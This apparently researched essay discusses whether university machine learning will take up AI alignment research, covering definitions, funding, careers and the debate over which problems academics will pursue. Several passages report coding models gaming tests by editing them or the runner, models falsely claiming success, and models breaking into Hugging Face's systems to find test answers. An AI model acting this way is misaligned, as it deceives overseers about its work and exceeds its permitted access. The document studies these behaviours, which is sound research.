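# Will university machine learning take up AI alignment research?

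## Alignment research and how university machine learning works

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It developed largely outside universities. For years, most of the people doing it worked independently or at a few AI companies and nonprofits, and much of their writing appeared in company reports and blog posts. Academic machine learning is a far larger community of researchers who work or trained at universities and publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences. The three leading ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR ("the main conferences"). People disagree about whether large numbers of these researchers will take up alignment, and about which of its problems they will choose.

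### A coding model that edits its tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the answer it should give. AI companies use tests like these to train models that write code. The model attempts a programming task many times, the tests score each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. The developer wants working code, but passing the tests doesn't guarantee it. A model can also pass by opening the test file and changing the expected answer. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

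In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, reviewed the logs of one of its models on tasks from real software projects. The model tampered with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the program that runs them in 8.3%. In an environment that the team had already hardened, these attempts passed less often than average. But attempts that retrieved the finished solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall, and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that passes. The team then added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that checked how the model reached each answer. On three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model solved by shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40% to 61%.

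*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes it hard to argue that a model that cheats on a coding test has simply misread the task. The researchers took tasks from existing coding benchmarks and altered a test so that it contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires the function to reject 7. They also told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. No honest solution could pass, so any pass meant that the model had gone against its instructions. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks built from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those built from small self-contained puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the input being tested. On a variant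 where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% once it had the option of handing the task back to a human.

A model that can write a prime-number function but changes the test instead has an alignment problem rather than a lack of skill, and making it more capable does not reliably fix this. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often, but clear evidence that they do it in more elaborate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. Cases like this show why definitions of alignment mention very capable systems, since a remedy that works on a weak model may fail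 on a stronger one.

### Alignment and AI safety

Researchers do not share a single definition of alignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Those groups can want different things. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, observe that most current research has a narrower working aim, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They explain that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have, which leaves researchers to measure behaviour.

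AI safety is a wider subject than alignment. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software is unsafe even though it does what its user intends. Thieves who copy a model's parameters from a company's servers also create a safety problem, however well the model behaves. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats alignment as one part of the challenge of making powerful AI trustworthy.

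Surveys that count papers usually count AI safety, and each defines it differently. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro used language models to sort conference papers by title and abstract. Their safety category covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Research on discrimination goes in a separate ethics category, and research on general reliability in another. An attack that fools a narrow image classifier counts as reliability, while an attack on a language model counts as safety. Research on how models represent information counts as safety even for toy models, but explanations meant for people affected by automated decisions count as ethics.

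A count of AI safety papers means little without its definition of safety. An earlier survey by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, whose definition included robustness in general, labelled 1,882 papers as safety. Only 27% of those fell into Silva's narrower safety category. The difference comes from the definitions, not from a mistake in either survey. Silva chose the narrow definition because AI companies' own safety policies follow it, but also criticised it for leaving out harm to Black communities.

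### Strands of research

Surveys also divide safety work into strands, and arguments about universities often turn on which strands are growing.

- Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internals: the parameters that training sets, the activations that the model computes as it processes an input, and the gradients that show how its output would change if those numbers changed.
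- Alignment training changes how a model behaves through further training, for instance by using people's judgements of its answers as the reward.
- Red-teaming is the organised search, by people or by programs, for inputs that bring out harmful or unintended behaviour.
- Adversarial robustness research tries to build models that keep behaving as intended when someone constructs inputs to make them fail.
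- Scalable oversight research looks for ways in which people can supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
- Research on scheming and deception asks whether, and when, models mislead the people overseeing them, for example by behaving well only when they appear to be under test.
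- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal, in order to study it under known conditions, much as biologists study fruit flies.
- Control research concerns safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model turns out to be misaligned.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical theory about what it is for a system to have goals, make decisions and accept correction.

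Several of these, most clearly dangerous-capability evaluation, belong to AI safety more than to alignment in the strict sense. The strands also overlap. A student interested in the test-editing model might deliberately train the same habit into a small model, look for an internal signal that precedes the edit, and use that signal to train the habit away. That one paper would combine a model organism, interpretability and an attempt at alignment training, so anyone classifying papers by a single main strand would have to choose among the three.

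### Open-weight, closed and frontier models

Researchers' options also depend on whether a model is open-weight or closed. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" usually implies that the developer has also released the code and training data. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it requests and read its responses through the owner's service.

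A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Large companies usually build these models, and most are closed, but an open model can also be a frontier model. In mid-2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They also warned that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

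The two coding studies show the difference in practice. The Qwen Team trained its own model, so it could watch the behaviour during training and change the reward. Zhong and colleagues, two of them at Carnegie Mellon University and one at the AI company Anthropic, only needed to send tasks to each model and read the code it returned, so they could study closed models as easily as open ones. To find out what happened inside GPT-5 just before it special-cased a test, they would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. Interpretability research at universities therefore relies mostly on open-weight models.

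### How a university group works

The basic unit of academic machine learning is a group of perhaps five to fifteen people led by one professor. Most of them are PhD students, who learn to do research by doing it for three to six years, depending on the country. The group may also include one or two postdoctoral researchers, who have a doctorate and are looking for a permanent post. The professor sets the general direction and finds the money, while the students run the experiments and write most of the code and much of the text.

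Grants provide most of the money for university machine learning research. A professor submits a proposal for a multi-year project to a public agency, a foundation or a company. The funder asks other experts to assess it and may take six months or longer to answer. The grant pays for students' stipends, their travel and some of their computing. It also loosely ties the group to a subject, because the professor has promised results on it and will need to show them when applying for the next grant.

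Unlike most scientists, machine learning researchers publish mainly in conferences rather than journals. The main conferences each meet once a year, and researchers plan the academic year around their submission deadlines, which fall around September for ICLR, around January for ICML and in May for NeurIPS. Each paper goes to several reviewers, who work in the same field and do not know the authors' names. They write comments and give scores, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. The conferences accept 20–30% of submissions, and authors commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference, whose deadline is never more than a few months away. Many groups also post their papers online immediately as preprints, and present early results at workshops, which are small meetings attached to the conferences with lighter review.

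After the PhD, a student may join a company, often one where they spent a summer as an intern, or seek an academic post. University hiring committees read candidates' publications, hear them give a talk and ask senior researchers for letters. In the United States, a new assistant professor then has about six years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent appointment. That decision again depends heavily on published papers, outside letters and grants, and anyone denied tenure has to leave.

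Students already in a group can switch topics within months, and a clever one can submit an alignment paper by the next deadline. Building a group around the subject takes far longer. A professor who decided to do this in December 2026 would choose new students over the winter, see them arrive in autumn 2027 and could probably expect their first conference papers in 2028. Those students would be looking for jobs in the early 2030s.

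### What "taking up alignment" can mean

Research topics and careers change at such different speeds that the different meanings of uptake need to be considered separately. People who say universities are taking up alignment may mean that more papers on it are appearing, more academics are working on it, or academics are working on the problems that matter most.

By Silva's count, the share of papers on AI safety at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But a paper is weak evidence of commitment, because a group that has studied robustness for a decade can test its method on a language model, call the result safety research, and then return to its old subject.

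People are harder to count than papers. The relevant events are a professor redirecting a group toward alignment, a student choosing it as a thesis topic, or a department hiring someone for their work on it. A PhD graduate may also leave the university to join a safety organisation (a nonprofit, fellowship, funder or company team that exists specifically for AI safety). Academic training has then contributed to alignment, though the graduate's later work may never show up in a count of university papers.

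The choice of problems is the hardest thing to measure, because experts disagree about which problems are important. Surveys are also biased toward work that is already well defined. Arb Research, a research group, tried to include early and half-formed work in its long 2025 review of technical safety agendas, but conceded that it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which one can already write a paper. If the most important questions are still too vague for that, neither a review of publications nor a conference will capture them.

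The four main views on the future of alignment research at universities are about different things. The first, that academics will enter the field in large numbers, is mainly about papers and people. The second, that universities will do the publishable parts and leave the central problems, is about which problems academics choose, so it could hold even if the number of papers rose steeply. The third, that the decisive work will stay in companies and specialised institutes, is about where the people able to do that work will be and which models they will have. The fourth comes from critics of the prevailing safety agenda, who reject the usual list of important problems and might even see a large academic move into today's alignment research as a loss.

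## The view that university researchers will enter in large numbers

The simplest reason to expect many academics to move into alignment is that most research happens at universities, which also have most of the people who could do the work. Funders new to the subject will look for researchers there, and public concern about AI gives both funders and researchers a reason to start. Students can also experiment on capable models, which earlier alignment researchers mostly lacked. These reasons don't imply that universities are the best place for the work.

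### The 2023 forecast

A PhD student at the University of Amsterdam made this argument in 2023 in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a post written quickly on a train and published on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the risk that AI might wipe out humanity had just become general news. The student reasoned that most people who now wanted to do safety research would come from academia. Most people who now wanted to fund it would choose academic-style research, partly because the talent is there and partly because it is the "normal" thing to do. The student therefore expected academic safety research to grow faster than the work of nonprofits and independent researchers. With less certainty, the student expected it to outgrow companies' safety work too, but gave no reason for this.

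The evidence came from the student's own university. One faculty member had begun to think about existential safety and wanted to design a course that included scalable oversight. At least four others were reading about the subject with an open mind. The student called this weak evidence, which is fair, since it covers about five people at one university at a time when the subject was widely in the news.

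The student's post advised turning the best ideas from the forums into papers, or at least preprints, because academics mostly read papers. The case for doing a doctorate could become stronger or weaker, since an academic career in alignment would be easier but each additional academic might matter less once many others were doing similar work. The post also advised funders who specialise in AI safety to work out which research academia would cover and put more of their own money into the rest.

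One commenter wanted specialist funders to refuse almost any project that could probably win an ordinary academic grant. The commenter expected most academic safety work to have little to do with preventing extinction, but thought perhaps 0.05% of it would be critical because academia is so large.

### Where the researchers are

Counts of papers support the claim about talent. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) uses a language model to sort 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by their authors' employers. Universities alone produced 18,335, companies alone 2,594, and mixed teams 7,441. The model could not place the remaining 16,462, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of them by hand and found that 62% came from universities alone and 30% from mixed teams. If that small sample is representative, universities alone wrote about 64% of the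 preprints and companies alone about 9%.

These figures overstate the role of universities, because companies publish only part of what they do. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complained that Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on papers and stricter internal review. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The share could have fallen because universities are doing more research or because companies are publishing less of theirs.

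The kind of talent alignment needs also matters. Universities have most of the people who write AI papers, but probably not most of those with experience of the strongest models. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Company papers also have more influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI papers from companies and universities. After allowing for topic, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, against at most 1–2% for a university paper.

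### Money and public attention

New York State is the clearest recent example of new money taking the usual route. In January 2026, the state university system announced an AI research centre at Binghamton University, with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026). The lead donor, Tom Secunda, is a Binghamton graduate and a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. The centre launched in November with more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026). They will test frontier models, develop ways of measuring them and train younger researchers.

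An arrangement like this makes entry easy, since nobody has to change employer. For the same reason, it would be wrong to count 80 new alignment researchers. The centre also covers hardware security, biosecurity, the mathematical limits of AI, and applications in medicine and infrastructure, so a scientist could join without changing subject.

The same reasoning appears on a much smaller scale at the University of Virginia, where Mace AI, a security company that tests AI agents by attacking them, is paying for one doctoral student in 2026–27, with an option to renew. Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, said in UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* that strong universities produce ideas the company could not produce alone.

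Some funders are trying to draw in whole disciplines. The international fund behind the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has over £27 million and offers grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more. It wants contributions from fields such as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Its academic advisers tend to argue from what their own subjects can offer. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, favours provable guarantees because a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure, where training will exploit any loophole that raises the score. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley wants guarantees because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, thinks that cognitive science's knowledge of human intelligence can guide the development of aligned AI. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning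 department at Carnegie Mellon, thinks the goals may be simple to state but will take a great deal of research to make concrete. Advisers can be expected to speak well of their own fund, but their reasons suggest that people enter a field when they notice that a tool they already have might work on a new problem.

Public attention has affected students as well as donors. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the AI publication Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In the same article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" and saw no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs beginners with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS is not part of a university, but its admission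 rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, so most applicants have to look elsewhere. Some will find a student group such as VAISI at the University of Virginia, which took applications in 2026 for introductory fellowships in AI safety and policy.

Student demand can also lead professors to change research topics. In 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that it had led some language-processing researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients."

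*Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, while the rest of the humanities job market is very poor. This is evidence that universities create posts in response to public interest, but the posts are for a handful of philosophers, and the philosophy of AI is much wider than alignment.

### Something concrete to study

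Ten years ago a student who wanted to work on alignment had little to experiment on. CoRe Safe AI, a centre at Carnegie Mellon, says on its website that early safety work either dealt with the machines of the day, such as self-driving cars, or theorised about systems that did not yet exist. Highly capable general models have made experiments possible, so a student can now give a coding model an impossible task and see whether it edits the tests to pass. The centre welcomes this, but warns that studying only today's systems may draw attention away from problems that have not yet appeared.

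AI safety has shifted towards technical work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces the field's research directions through dated events. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of these events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. The paper also includes the best precedent for a large academic move, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF began as a safety topic, and papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

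Thousands of researchers took up RLHF, an alignment method, within four years. But it spread because it became the standard way to make a chatbot useful, and by then most people using it probably did not think of themselves as working on safety. Research on how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors has no comparable commercial use yet. The spread of RLHF is therefore evidence that researchers will enter in large numbers when a method helps to build better products, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the field.

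### Independence and training

Supporters also give reasons why universities ought to do this work, which is a different matter from whether they will.

The most common reason given for this view is that university researchers are independent of the AI companies. In August 2026, after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) pointed out that the public knew of the failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins, a title that is a small sign of universities taking up the field. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, justified the Binghamton centre in similar terms: "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word."

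A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, and that most of their comments concerned how a finding would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers then avoided projects they did not expect to get approved, the employee said. Professors face no such review when they publish.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls universities the obvious hosts for public evaluation of the models that scientists use. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* adds that few companies can pay for research that takes a decade to produce results, and that even their budgets rise and fall with the market. The value of such long-term research depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three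 months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

The argument from independence applies to outsiders in general, so a government institute or a nonprofit could also fill the role. University researchers are not entirely free of company money either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back The Alignment Project, alongside governments and charities. A grant with many backers still ties researchers to these companies, though much more weakly than a salary would.

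The argument from training is stronger, because companies and nonprofits mostly hire people trained at universities. Stanford HAI's directors make talent central to their case, but they admit that universities lack the computing power, data, and mix of researchers and engineers needed to teach people to build large models.

### From entering to staying

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people who enter the subject will remain in it, and remain at universities.

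Changing fields can put researchers at a disadvantage. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university between 2013 and 2023. They measured how far each applicant's previous degree was from the chosen programme. After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, they found that the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed field were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given point, but they published about as much as the others and their papers were cited about as often. Earlier research that Xiang and colleagues cite found that established scientists avoid large changes of subject even when substantial grants reward them.

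The penalties for changing fields hardly apply to most machine-learning researchers, since someone who studies robustness can move to red-teaming without leaving the discipline. They fall on the mathematicians and cognitive scientists whom The Alignment Project hopes to attract. A letter from a referee in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although that result was not statistically significant on the study's main measure. If it holds, the first few alignment professors in a department could make it easier for others to enter the field.

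The larger risk is that people take up alignment and then leave the university. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese-language article, summarises a working paper by economists who tracked about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in one five years later. Annual pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities.

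Industry attracts professors with research resources as well as money. The same article reports that when the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. A professor who becomes more serious about alignment may therefore have more reason to leave for industry.

Departures seem to have sped up in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays reporting by The Information that Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, and thinks it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with little equipment. When professors leave, the university also loses the students they would have trained.

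By contrast, more new graduates are taking academic jobs. According to Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went into academic jobs. In 2024, 31.59% took academic posts and 62.75% went to industry. Industry's share peaked in 2022, at 77% according to Robbins's *Universities Would Prefer Not To* but 70.7% according to 爱范儿, which cites the AI Index, so the size of the fall is uncertain. These figures cover all of AI and end before the departures of 2026. Universities may well be keeping more of their new PhDs while losing more of their established professors.

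People can also enter alignment research without increasing universities' share of it. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent nonprofit, to look for safety guarantees like those in cryptography.

### What would have to happen

Since paper counts are weak evidence of commitment, the view needs more than a rising number of papers. If it is right, most of the following should be visible by about 2030:

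- Under a single fixed definition of alignment, university output grows faster than that of companies and independent researchers. Headcounts show the same pattern, since companies leave much of their work unpublished.
- Most of the growth comes from people with no earlier connection to dedicated safety organisations.
- Groups that published a first alignment paper in 2024 or 2025 are still working on the subject several years later, including after the grant that drew them in has ended.
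- Departments hire for alignment and give tenure for it. Tenure decisions on people hired in 2026 will mostly come too late to count, so early evidence will have to come from job advertisements and appointments.
- The number of professors supervising alignment students rises even after subtracting those who leave for companies.
- Ordinary science agencies fund the work from their regular budgets, as the student in Amsterdam expected.

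If the 2023 forecast proves wrong, the most likely reason is that company safety teams grew faster than university groups. Academia's share of the field would then shrink even as the number of academics in it multiplied.

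## The view that universities will do the publishable parts and leave the central problems

Many alignment researchers outside universities expect academics to enter the field but work on the wrong problems. PhD students and their supervisors need papers at established conferences, which favour measurable results on existing models. On this view, the most important problems concern future systems more capable than the people supervising them, and there is no accepted test for a solution. University research will therefore grow around the measurable problems, and much of it will be called alignment research without helping to solve the most important ones.

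### What a student can publish

This view appears in several replies to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, the 2023 forecast of academic growth. One commenter, who admitted to having little data, wrote that serious AI venues rarely accept a paper unless it shows that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon. The commenter therefore expected academic safety research to be mostly about the near term.

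Academic safety research of that kind is older than the worry about extinction. The commenter mentioned a University of York laboratory for safe autonomous systems and a programme on the same subject at DARPA, the US military's research agency. New money would probably go to similar work, such as the hazard analysis that aircraft undergo before certification, or making a chatbot follow its developer's explicit intentions when users try to make it misbehave. It would probably not go to aligning a fully autonomous agent with the implicit interests of all humans. The commenter could not imagine how anyone would publish enough on that problem in the usual venues for a dissertation.

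The prediction about money now looks too pessimistic, since The Alignment Project funds theoretical work on guarantees. The doubt about dissertations has more support. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a journal for work that deserves more rigorous review than a blog post gets but would struggle at a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve on a popular benchmark. The founders would naturally see such a gap, but they also describe it as a common complaint. If hiring committees come to respect the journal, students will have somewhere to publish this work and the argument will be much weaker.

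Another commenter thought academics would prefer adversarial robustness and interpretability to alignment proper. "Shiny publishable projects" might distract elite academics, while the staff of a nonprofit such as Redwood Research would keep working on the core problems. The commenter added that universities might partly make up for this with more people and better training.

Publication can also affect how researchers treat a problem once they have chosen it. *The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022) urged the field to become a respected academic discipline. Simon Skade replied that academics would pick subproblems they could solve quickly and optimise for those, without trying to understand the core difficulties. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a similar effect of benchmarks. Once one kind of model does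 well on a popular benchmark, researchers have a reason to keep improving it, and the alternatives lose ground. Alignment has the further difficulty that a benchmark is a stand-in for what people want, and anyone who could reliably measure the gap could use that measurement to build a better benchmark.

### Why the hardest problems lack tests

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment is harder to measure than most of machine learning. It distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, experts agree on whether an answer is correct. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong.

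Researchers who try to make models more capable usually get a clear signal, because they can score a model on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and then make a difficult and imprecise judgment about how well the results apply to the powerful system.

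Other sciences can often correct such judgements by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

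Bowkis and colleagues, of Britain's AI Security Institute, were writing about plans to have AI agents do alignment research, so their argument is not specifically about universities. Company teams lack these tests too. The claim that universities in particular will avoid the central problems also depends on the pressure to publish, and companies have pressures of their own.

### The streetlight argument

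The independent researcher John Wentworth gives the fullest statement of this view in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). It begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly work on easier problems instead of the central ones, and he offers two explanations.

The first reason is that researchers who work on the hardest problems tend to leave the field. For example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, might each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check. She comes to understand why this is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. He gets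 small, tangible results, so he carries on. His funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, though they can't easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems.

Wentworth's second explanation is that newcomers flinch from the hard part. Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would remove the feedback her methods depend on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that near-term AIs will solve the rest.

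These stories are about the alignment field as a whole. Wentworth mostly blames its recruitment of typical science undergraduates through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Companies also select among ideas, in Wentworth's account, because a chief executive who wants to win the race will adopt whichever theory of safety permits racing. A university might serve Alice better than a short fellowship, since a PhD would give her years to make progress, provided she can publish something along the way.

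Wentworth's remedy also relies on universities, though not on their machine-learning departments. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who tend to see ways to approach the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Wentworth does not think a machine-learning doctorate gives comparable general skill.

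The argument is weak because Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers to other essays for the evidence. Selection explains why people would drift toward easy problems, but as Wentworth acknowledges, those could still be the right ones. A critical reviewer on LessWrong thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was a sensible preference for tractable work, and noted that in many fields most research is poor while a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of researchers flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

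Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to deploy a system while such a problem remains unsolved. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders and policymakers do not understand, which researchers and funders also tend to neglect. If Dai is right, a large academic move into publishable alignment work could do harm.

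This argument assumes that leaders wait for solutions before deploying AI. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If leaders ignore even obvious problems, solving those problems does little to hasten deployment. The same commenter suggested that legible problems might be the more important ones. Dai's milder point, that obscure problems attract too few researchers, does not depend on how leaders behave.

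### Replies

The simplest reply is that getting models to do what their developers want is most of the alignment problem. A commenter on the 2023 forecast thought that getting agents to robustly do what their trainers want would be "a huge win". Choosing good values for a controllable system would then plausibly be easier, and only partly technical, since moral philosophers and political scientists already work on such questions. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, likewise describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. On this definition, research on making chatbots follow their developers' instructions addresses the main problem, but it solves that problem only if the compliance lasts when models become too capable for people to check.

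A related reply is that today's models already misbehave in ways that matter. The test-editing described earlier is one example, and Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for others in models current in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

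Researchers disagree about how far such studies help with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA*, listed the people they knew to be working directly on aligning it: the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and "some scattered people" at universities or working independently. They counted most other safety research as indirect, but did not say that doing it was a mistake. Neither works on alignment, and they later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

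Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on scalable supervision, interpretability and how training generalises to new situations. His centre pursues the kind of foundational research that Nguyen and Barnett had in mind, but he thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress does not help. Incremental work also becomes more relevant as AI improves, because the problems of present models come to resemble the long-term ones. But he agreed that machine-learning researchers predictably undervalue foundational work, and saw a real chance that other methods would fail if AI began to improve very quickly.

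Another commenter gave a reason to expect that failure, arguing that people who aim to align current systems will gravitate toward methods that work only because the models are weak. For example, reading a model's code to see whether it edited the tests works only as long as the reader can recognise the trick. This is the main technical disagreement, and results on present models alone cannot settle it.

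A third reply is that the field needs academic discipline. PabloAMC argued that the field lacked well-defined problems, that writing papers forces researchers to state problems concretely, and that some over-optimisation of imperfect measures would be better than being unable to measure much progress. Lukas Gloor objected that oversimplified problems will mislead people into thinking alignment is easier than it is. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, added that researchers cannot simply decide to have well-defined problems while they are still looking for the right way to think about the subject.

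In the same discussion, Jaime Sevilla proposed that the existing alignment community state the problems and academics solve them. His example was ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that a University of Toronto team won in 2012 with a neural network called AlexNet. Byrnes doubted that academics had an advantage even on clearly defined problems. He argued that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, yet company researchers had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Sevilla answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for explaining a model's predictions.

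The case for academics as outside critics is stronger than the case for them as problem-solvers. Transformer reported a warning from researchers who compared studies of scheming AI with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. They noted that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming, and that its members might read too much into behaviour they expected to find. Academic critics could be most useful in judging what an experiment on today's models shows about future ones, a judgement that Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy.

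Ordinary academic research may also help indirectly. In 2020, Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to estimate how much of that research was relevant to alignment. One commenter thought the estimate for core problems should be much lower, but agreed that some mainstream work, especially on foundations, significantly helps alignment research. They wanted to count improvements to the wider field separately from work on the problem itself.

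### What counts as central, and what would refute the view

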